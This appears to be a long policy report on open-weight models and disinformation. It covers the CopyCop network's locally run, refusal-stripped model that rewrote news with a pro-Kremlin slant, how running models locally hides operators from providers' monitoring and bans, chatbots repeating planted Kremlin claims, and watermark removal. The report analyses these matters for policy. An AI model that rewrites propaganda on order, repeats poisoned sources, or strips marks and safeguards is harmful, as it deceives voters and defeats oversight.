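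Icard and colleagues found traces of the operators' instructions or other signs of AI on 50 of the 84 sites. They used a Qwen model to search for them and did not measure its accuracy against human readers. One article, about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, included a ten-point checklist on which the model had recorded its progress. The model had to rewrite the source in French, leave out references to other media, condemn Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and the Ukrainian army, and portray Vladimir Putin positively. It also had to focus on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, and it wrote that the source did not.

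The operators seem to have used the same instructions whatever an article was about, and the effects are visible across the collection. For example, 11 percent of the sentences in an average CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in the journalists' articles, as one would expect if the model had been told to remove references to other media.

### What the model did

The network used the model mainly to fill its websites with ordinary-looking news. The model rewrote articles from real outlets, usually with a political slant, so that each site would look like an active publication. It also helped the network expand into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. People produced the most important false stories. Recorded Future believes that the center prepared most of them, and Dougan some, using forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with supposed whistleblowers.

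A small model can rewrite news easily because the source article supplies the facts. The work also takes little hardware. If all 300 sites published a 400-word article every hour, as the 2024 sites seemed to do, the network would need 7,200 articles a day. That is about 3.8 million tokens, or 44 a second. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so an RTX 5090 could generate up to 400 tokens a second. Even at half that speed, one card would finish the day's articles in about five and a half hours, using about 60 cents of electricity.

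Renting the Qwen model priced earlier would cost about $12 a day for the same output. Saving $11 a day hardly matters to an operation with military funding, so cost is unlikely to explain the private server. CopyCop more plausibly uses it to avoid a provider's refusals and bans, which fits both the Treasury's account and Dougan's complaints about Western models.

Removing the model's refusals may have made the output worse, since Recorded Future points out that this can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. It found articles in which the model had failed to produce JSON, a format that lets software separate a headline from the body text. But stray instructions had also appeared in DCWeekly's articles when the operators were using GPT-3. The local model cannot be the only cause of such mistakes, since someone who read the articles before publishing them would have caught most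 of them.

### What AI changed at DCWeekly

The best measurements of how AI affected the operation come from the period when it used OpenAI's model. Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything DCWeekly published, including 22,889 articles from between April and November 2023, and compared its output before and after the change in September. For the topic scores in the table, a model rated how well each description fitted an article, from 0 to 1.

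| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day (before AI = 1) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mix of topics within an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The increase in output is probably real, but AI may not account for all of it. DCWeekly's output had slowed considerably in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staff.

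The operators also used AI to choose what to publish. Some articles still contained a score for the importance of the source story and an explanation of it. One story about alleged abuses by the American tax authority scored 75. Because a model could add the desired slant, the operators no longer had to copy from outlets that shared their views. They could take stories from mainstream media or translate them from Russian.

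Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics as a result. The figure in the table is indirect evidence for this, because it averages how mixed each article was, and a site could score high by publishing the same mixture every day. The wider choice of sources is better evidence. The topics changed partly because of the war that began in Israel and Gaza in October, but articles mentioned guns and crime more often even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

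Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 Americans. They drew ten articles at random from each period and asked readers how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods clearly increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

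AI therefore let the operators publish more than twice as much without a measurable loss of persuasive effect. However, the older articles were copied from writers at other partisan outlets, so the comparison is less demanding than it may seem. The survey also did not measure the effect of the invented scandals for which the network is best known. Nobody has published a similar comparison of the network's output before and after it adopted Llama, so the gain from running a local model remains unmeasured.

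### How the false stories reached people

Most of CopyCop's websites have had almost no audience of their own. Recorded Future reported in June 2024 that social media users had shared the new AI-written articles little or not at all. A year later, it examined 35 of the network's sites aimed at Americans and found that only six had carried one of the network's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were just republishing rewritten news, perhaps until the operators needed them.

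The stories that spread had help from people with social media followings. In April 2024 the fake London Crier claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. One social media post about it received more than 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future counted the story among the few the network wrote by hand.

In June 2025, a CopyCop site impersonating Armenia's Green Party accused the French nuclear company Orano of helping the American government bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. The site cited "French media reports" and linked to an article that had appeared two days earlier on a fake French site in the same network, so readers who followed the link would have found what looked like independent confirmation. Social media accounts that regularly promote CopyCop's stories then shared the accusation.

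Recorded Future found that pro-Russian influencers supplied much of the network's reach. Two of them once posted the same text within 20 minutes of each other. During Moldova's 2025 election campaign, fan accounts for famous people such as Ivanka Trump spread the operation's content to millions of followers, according to Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*. Members of the US Congress also repeated an early DCWeekly story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* reports that several stories received millions of views, sometimes after Western politicians shared them.

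These people were the scarce resource. A model can fill another hundred websites overnight, but that does not bring in readers. The operators already had more websites than they used, and better writing would probably have made little difference to the unused ones. Chen and colleagues found that political chatbots have the same difficulty reaching an audience.

Websites without human readers may still influence chatbots that search the web. Dougan said in January 2025 that he wanted to affect AI models in this way. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The questions concerned subjects that mainstream media had hardly covered, so the chatbots had few other sources, and the rate for ordinary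 questions is probably much lower. The study was not specifically about CopyCop. But if more people get their news from chatbots, the network's large supply of unread articles could become more useful to it.

The sanctions and exposure have not stopped the operation. The 84 French sites that Icard and colleagues studied have shut down, but Hock reports that the network tried to influence two German state elections in 2026. It also targeted an AI data center in Armenia with three fabricated reports between June 24 and July 13, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026). In one, the network invented an imminent earthquake risk, and in another it impersonated the Iranian military to present the building as a legitimate target. Each successive report reached more people.

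### What a provider can see

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to Chinese operators. One group posed as ordinary Americans and wrote comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy.

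OpenAI could see that the users wrote their requests in Chinese, asked for comments in English and hid their location with VPNs. One group uploaded its internal work reports for ChatGPT to edit. The reports described how to build trustworthy Facebook personas, keep backup accounts ready and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded from this material that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

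If the operators had used a local model, OpenAI would have had none of this evidence. The same investigation included another set of accounts on X, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of them seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, and the company had no record of how their operators had written the posts. It could link them to the tariff campaign only because the accounts reposted one another and responded to the same posts, which any outsider could also have noticed.

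OpenAI has its own interests here, since the campaigns attacked the company and the data centers it needs, but it judged their effect to be minimal. It placed them in category one of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from one to six by how far their content spreads. Category one means that the content stayed on one platform and within its original community. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four and have reached category five. In category four, mainstream media pick up a story, and in category five, celebrities or politicians amplify it.

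So the operation with the small local model had far more reach than the ones with access to ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, because different companies assigned the ratings and people did most of the work on CopyCop's most successful stories. Still, it supports the view that an operation's contacts matter more than the quality of its model.

Reports like OpenAI's undercount local use because a company can count only the operations that use its own service. CopyCop could have appeared in OpenAI's records in 2023. If it wrote everything on its own server in 2025, it would have disappeared from those records even as it grew from twelve sites in early 2024 to more than 300. A fall in the number of operations that providers report could therefore mean that fewer operations exist or that more have moved to local models.

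There are signs that others intend to do the same. OpenAI says that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI does not know why the operators in its June report chose an American service instead. Few operations are known to have used local models, but the number of known cases is a poor measure of how many exist. Investigators learned about CopyCop's models partly because Dougan talked about them in public, let a television crew film his code and published articles that still contained the model's remarks, all of which a more careful operator could easily avoid.

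## The US review of 2024 and the EU AI Act

In the summer of 2024, the United States and the European Union each settled on an official approach to open-weight models. A US agency advised the government to monitor them without restricting them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force that August, exempts most of them from some of its paperwork and places heavier duties on the largest. Both approaches use a model's size as a rough guide to its danger, which works badly for political deception because small models are good enough for most of it.

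### What the American agency advised

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, prepared the report. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. NTIA concluded in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but the agency did not rule out future ones.

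The order concerned "dual-use" models, which could seriously threaten security, for example by helping somebody design a biological weapon. Its definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA took 10 billion as the lower limit. That excludes the smallest Llama 2, Zephyr and the two uncensored Llama models that CopyCop may have used. NTIA knew that such limits go out of date, and pointed out in the chapter *Recommendations* that Llama 3 8B, released after the order, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

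In its chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, NTIA called assessments of the disinformation risk "mixed". Some researchers expected language models to make campaigns cheaper, larger and better written, and to tempt more political groups into running them. Others replied that the bottleneck had always been distribution, not writing. NTIA didn't take a side, but it identified the disagreement as whether sheer volume could overwhelm platform moderators. CopyCop's hundreds of unread websites are evidence for the view that distribution is the bottleneck.

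NTIA was less consistent about deepfakes of politicians. It wrote that open models had introduced a marginal risk to democratic processes, but also that they might not make the problem substantially worse, since closed models could produce deepfakes too. Its American example was a January 2024 robocall, made with a proprietary voice model, in which a fake Biden discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. In India, campaigners used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name. According to some accounts after the election, the confusion people had feared did not occur, and the technology helped politicians speak to voters in the country's 22 official languages.

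OpenAI told NTIA that it could stop state-backed hackers from using ChatGPT only because the model was closed. With the weights, they could have run it on their own hardware. NTIA replied in *Geopolitical Considerations* that the hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available. Both points apply to influence operations. CopyCop moved from OpenAI's models to models on its own server, while the Chinese operators whom OpenAI exposed in 2026 were still using ChatGPT.

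The chapter *Policy Approaches* compares restricting the weights, monitoring the models, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could keep dangerous abilities from criminals and rival states, but they would achieve little if other countries kept releasing equally capable models. They might also push research abroad and conflict with constitutional protection of speech. NTIA preferred monitoring mainly because a ban would cut off the research needed to find out how dangerous the models are.

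Under NTIA's plan, the government would draw up a list of specific risks. For each one it would choose early warning signs, set a threshold for acting and prepare responses. Restricting weights was one possible response, and better moderation on social networks was another. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the staff and expertise to carry out the plan.

It also recommended that officials track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimates that this time has averaged four months since January 2026. Few governments can write and pass a rule that quickly, so most would need to prepare their response beforehand.

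### What became of the advice

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the policy NTIA's report belonged to but did not withdraw the report itself. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published that month, kept to NTIA's advice against restrictions and did more to promote openness. It let developers choose between open and closed release and argued that American open models could become a standard worldwide. It also gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

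The plan kept some monitoring but narrowed it. A Commerce Department center was to test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and check Chinese models for signs of censorship and government propaganda. The plan did not set warning levels for other risks, including political deception by small models. Washington took up restrictions on weights again in 2026, before the government had built the system NTIA wanted for deciding whether to impose them.

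### How to measure marginal risk

NTIA took its method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The paper's 25 authors include many academics, as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all have an interest in openness. The evidence on CopyCop makes it possible to apply the method's six steps to political disinformation.

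The analyst begins by naming a threat precisely, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. For example, the analyst might name a state-funded network that publishes false stories on fake news sites, because "disinformation" is too broad.

The second step is to consider the risk that would exist without open models. CopyCop's forerunner, DCWeekly, published copies of other people's articles for months, and humans prepared the network's most successful stories. The third step is to list the existing defenses. Social networks remove accounts, governments impose sanctions, journalists expose the sites, and AI companies ban the operators. Only the bans stop working when the operators have their own model.

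The fourth step is to look for evidence of added risk, and the result depends on the baseline. The gain over having no AI is large, since DCWeekly more than doubled its output with AI, though it used a closed model. Compared with renting a model, running one locally saves a network like DCWeekly little money but frees it from refusals and bans. Nobody has shown that running a model locally brings in more readers.

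Fifth, the analyst asks how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. Platforms can still look for coordinated accounts, but nothing easily replaces a closed developer's record of requests.

The main assumption here is that readers will remain harder to get than text. This could stop being true if search chatbots increasingly repeat what they find on unread websites, or if campaigns find a cheap way to draw voters into conversations.

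On this analysis, open weights add little to the harm such a network does through its writing, but they add more by hiding the network from the companies best placed to notice it. The balance would be different for a single amateur, who could not have written thousands of posts alone but also has no influencers to spread them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Micah Musser's 2023 study of disinformation, for example, described the threat clearly and showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. But Musser did not examine the cost of distributing it, including the cost of maintaining fake profiles and avoiding moderation. Kapoor and colleagues thought distributing propaganda would probably cost more than writing it.

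The method doesn't always favor openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Older tools such as Photoshop took skill, whereas a novice can use a model that someone else has tuned to depict a particular person. Many such models run on a phone or a laptop. Unlike political propaganda, a single picture can do serious harm even if only a few classmates see it.

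### Small steps, late evidence and a moving baseline

A series of small marginal risks can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. Suppose regulators allow any model that is at most 10 percent more dangerous than the last, and each new release is 5 percent more dangerous. Every model passes, but after fifteen releases the danger has doubled:

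1.05¹⁵ = 2.08

The remedy proposed there is to decide first how much risk is tolerable in total and to measure every release against that fixed limit.

NTIA's version of the method is especially open to this objection. As NTIA explains in the chapter *Background*, it counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risks from closed models, from other technologies (including models with fewer than 10 billion parameters), and from weights already public. Each release therefore raises the baseline for the next. If a 7-billion-parameter model already writes convincing propaganda, a larger model that does the same adds no marginal risk, and NTIA did not examine the smaller one because of its size.

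The third condition makes sense because withholding a model achieves little when people can download another that is just as dangerous. NTIA also warned that releasing more unsafe models is not wise just because some already exist. But its method can show that each release was harmless by comparison without establishing that the releases were harmless together.

NTIA conceded that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a model had been released and could no longer be recalled. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for such proof could be a serious mistake. NTIA's partial answer was to test the strongest closed models, since open ones are likely to match them later.

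Researchers have already done some of this testing for persuasion. The closed models in the 2026 experiments with expert debaters give a rough idea of what open models may soon be able to do, though an open model that matches them on general tests may still persuade people better or worse than they do.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the same abilities can also carry a different risk in a new setting. They work at the research group Concordia AI and at Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, so a closed developer's interest doesn't explain their caution. Since a developer can't add effective safeguards to an open model after release, they recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities. They list large-scale persuasion among the dangers that need such limits, though their framework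 covers only models near the frontier.

### The case for holding some models back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, had already argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that openness had so far done far more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of the time probably did not pose the most extreme risks. They were concerned about models that could help build biological weapons, attack vital infrastructure or run highly effective influence campaigns.

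Their main argument is that the usual defense of open software does not apply to AI. When many people can read a program's code, somebody finds a flaw, a programmer fixes it, and users install the fix. A dangerous ability in a language model is harder to find and remove. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, people who want the dangerous ability have good reason to keep the old one.

Seger and colleagues looked for ways to keep the benefits of openness without releasing the weights to everyone. A developer could give researchers and auditors special access, let outsiders take part in decisions about the model, or release it in stages. OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. It published four versions between February and November, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Kapoor and colleagues report that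 it found no evidence of misuse during the release. The worry may have been exaggerated, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to propagandists.

The two groups disagree less about the facts than about who must provide evidence. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm before a government restricts a model. Seger and colleagues want a rigorous assessment before a developer releases one, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken restriction, can't be undone. Their view is hard to dismiss for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. It is less convincing for political persuasion, where the measured effects are moderate and mostly temporary, and it comes too late for the small models already released.

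### Which duties an open model escapes in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, and for the products that companies build with them. Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had four basic duties. It must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were already on the market by then, such as Llama 2, have until August 2027 to comply. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

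Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties but not from those on copyright and training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that allow only research, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement. Developers who charge for the model also lose the exemption.

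Llama 2's license would fail these standards because of its 700-million-user clause. Muse Spark Open's license would probably fail too, since larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement. Models under Apache 2.0, such as Mistral 7B, Qwen3 and Muse Glimmer, should pass. The exemption therefore favors the kind of license that the Open Source Initiative wanted from Meta, though it does not require developers to publish the training data itself.

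The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

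A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of such models should examine. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release and puts more weight on safeguards before release.

Fine-tuning rarely brings duties under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original figure isn't known outside the company that trained the model, the limit for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Zephyr's two training steps took at most 128 GPU hours. Even at the chips' top speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the limit.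 Removing a model's refusals takes a similarly small amount of training, so someone who does this and posts the result online normally has no duties under these rules.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the changes as later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new bans, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The summary mentions no change to the exemption for open models.

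### Counting the operations

A short formula gives a good estimate of how much computing it took to train a model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all. For the smallest Llama 2, the formula gives:

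6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

Meta's figures support the estimate. Training took 184,320 GPU-hours on A100 chips, which can each perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At top speed, they would have done 2.1 × 10²³ operations, so the formula implies that they ran at about 40 percent of their maximum, which is normal for training.

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 119 times the model's training compute. That compute is also slightly below 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission's guidelines use as a rough test of whether a language model counts as general-purpose.

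For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the weights active for each token. Developers often don't disclose how many tokens they trained recent models on, so the table's estimates for 2026 assume 36 trillion, the number Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in 2025.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
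| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8 |
| Qwen4 35B A3B | 3 | 36 (assumed) | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 | 36 (assumed) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 | 36 (assumed) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 | 36 (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 225 |

The real figures for 2026 could be well above or below these. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate synthetic training text. Gemma 4 31B would cross the threshold if trained on 54 trillion tokens, so a dense model that fits on a consumer GPU could conceivably count as a systemic risk. Qwen4 35B A3B would need 556 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro almost certainly exceeds the threshold, but few people could run it at home.

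On these estimates, Qwen4 35B A3B took less computing to train than the largest Llama 2, although it is a far stronger model. Better data, better training methods and distillation all produce more capability per operation. As a result, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, Dahlgren (2024) doubted for similar reasons that computing thresholds, including the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, capture what regulators care about.

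Training compute is only weakly related to how useful a model is for political misuse. In the British persuasion experiments, ten times the training compute added 1.6 points of persuasion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a model at the EU threshold, with 14 times as much compute, should be about 1.8 points more persuasive. Adding a reward model to Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.1 points. A propagandist who needs rewritten news articles gains even less from a larger model, since an 8-billion-parameter model can already rewrite them well enough.

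The threshold makes more sense for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where only the most capable models may be able to help an attacker. Lowering it far enough to cover CopyCop's probable models would also cover many models that people use for translation, coding and research, and would not remove the copies already on the network's server.

### Labels on political text

The AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. This rule now applies to both new and older systems. It took effect for new systems on August 2, 2026, and older ones had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Open-source systems are not exempt, but the Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible.

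Text is harder to mark than a picture because a label stored in the file is lost when somebody copies the words. One method hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Before each token, the software uses the previous one to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that knows the rule repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens, which should make up about half of ordinary text and more of marked text.

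If the method raises the green share to 60 percent, a 400-word article of about 533 tokens would have 320 green tokens instead of the expected 267. That is 4.6 standard deviations above average, which would almost never happen by chance. A 300-character comment of about 75 tokens would have 45 green tokens instead of 37 or 38. That is only 1.7 standard deviations above average, and about one human comment in twenty would score as high. The method therefore works better for articles than for the short posts typical of social media campaigns.

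A larger problem with open weights is that the pattern usually comes from the software that picks the tokens, not from the weights, so someone who runs the model at home can use a program that leaves it out. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also remove marks built into the weights, for example by fine-tuning. The absence of a mark therefore doesn't show whether a person wrote the text, and readers who learn to trust unmarked text could be easier to deceive.

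Under a separate rule, in force since August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to write published texts that inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The consent-software company Usercentrics says the Omnibus left this exemption unchanged. A political party doesn't have to label an AI-written leaflet that its press officer has checked, but an automated news site with no editor must label its articles. The Act does not cover personal use, so someone who posts AI-written political comments as a private hobby doesn't have to label them.

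The Act requires chatbots that talk to voters to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious. The American experiment with Claude suggests that disclosure may not make them less persuasive. The Act also classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, except for tools whose output voters never see directly. High-risk systems face stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight, but the Omnibus postponed these from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

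In principle, these rules apply to CopyCop, because the Act covers foreign operators whose output is used in the EU. The network's articles would need a label, since they carry invented bylines and no honest editor took responsibility for them. But its operators are unlikely to comply, because they work from Russia, are already under sanctions and depend on readers not knowing where the articles come from.

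## The open letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of their cost. Fortune (2026) reported that businesses were already questioning Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had allegedly stolen American research through distillation. On July 24, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign it, and on July 27 published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

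The letter first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. The later version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Ollama, LM Studio and Open WebUI, whose programs people use to run models at home.

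### The letter's argument

The signatories first argue on economic grounds that open weights widen access, because a startup or university can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save the most expensive models for the problems that need them. They say open weights also increase competition, since companies can compete to adapt and host a model as well as to train new ones. Their third economic argument is that open weights give customers control, because a company that holds the weights can keep its data in-house, test the model itself, run it wherever it likes and keep any improvements it makes.

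On safety, the signatories concede the main argument against open weights: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." They add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They argue that open models make that ability widely available and let a large community examine a model's behavior, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Attackers can breach closed models too, and outsiders may not notice when one fails. If a country relies on a handful of closed models, a failure in one can affect many people.

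The argument about defenders also assumes that closed developers won't give defenders what they need. The signatories don't argue for this assumption, but the refusals Hugging Face's staff met when they analyzed the July break-in are evidence for it.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepts the economic arguments, although he thinks open weights strengthen competition only "for some use cases". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputes the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

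His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as the American program to develop and distribute Covid vaccines showed. If an open-weight model turned out to give such help, its developer couldn't recall it.

Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries. He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. It could train such a model in secret and never release it, so rules on open weights wouldn't help. His second worry is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a powerful model, or that the model itself will behave dangerously. The ban wouldn't prevent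 that either, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

He proposes three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

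The testing proposal has a weakness similar to the one Amodei finds in a ban, because an American law can't make a Chinese company test a model before publishing it in China. He admits testing would have to be global and hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until China cooperated, the requirement would bind American developers of open models but not necessarily Moonshot, whose model started the dispute.

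Neither side wants a ban, so they mainly disagree about when evidence of danger should count. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to look for dangerous abilities before release. Kapoor and Seger had disagreed in much the same way over marginal risk.

### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out machines to run them. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both signed, back startups that benefit from cheap models. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing weights.

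Anthropic depends on selling access to closed models. It was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei opposed a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from competition, which counts against the accusation. But chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also slow its Chinese competitors. Nvidia too had a commercial reason to disagree with him, because chip controls would reduce its sales.

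### Cost, choice and a few closed providers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models were cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model was less successful, so comparing prices per run makes it look like better value than it was. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

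There is less evidence that companies hosting the same model compete on price. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, seven providers offered the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, but most charged the same as Moonshot (Willison, 2026). The license may discourage competition, because larger companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Customers could still switch providers if one raised its price or withdrew the model.

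Anthropic's experience supports the letter's warning about relying on a few closed providers. In the summer of 2026, the White House flagged a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. Anyone who had built a product on those models had to wait or switch, whereas a company with downloaded weights could have kept using them.

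Amodei doesn't answer this part of the letter. He also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of an authoritarian state, and open weights offer limited protection against a state that keeps its best model secret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper that favored holding some models back, considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.

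The largest open models spread power less widely than the letter implies. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Most people who use it therefore still depend on a hosting company, although they have several to choose from.

### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI estimated how long defenders have before an ability found in closed models appears in open-weight ones. It matched each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest were suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. In a longer test called "The Last Ones", models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network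 of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

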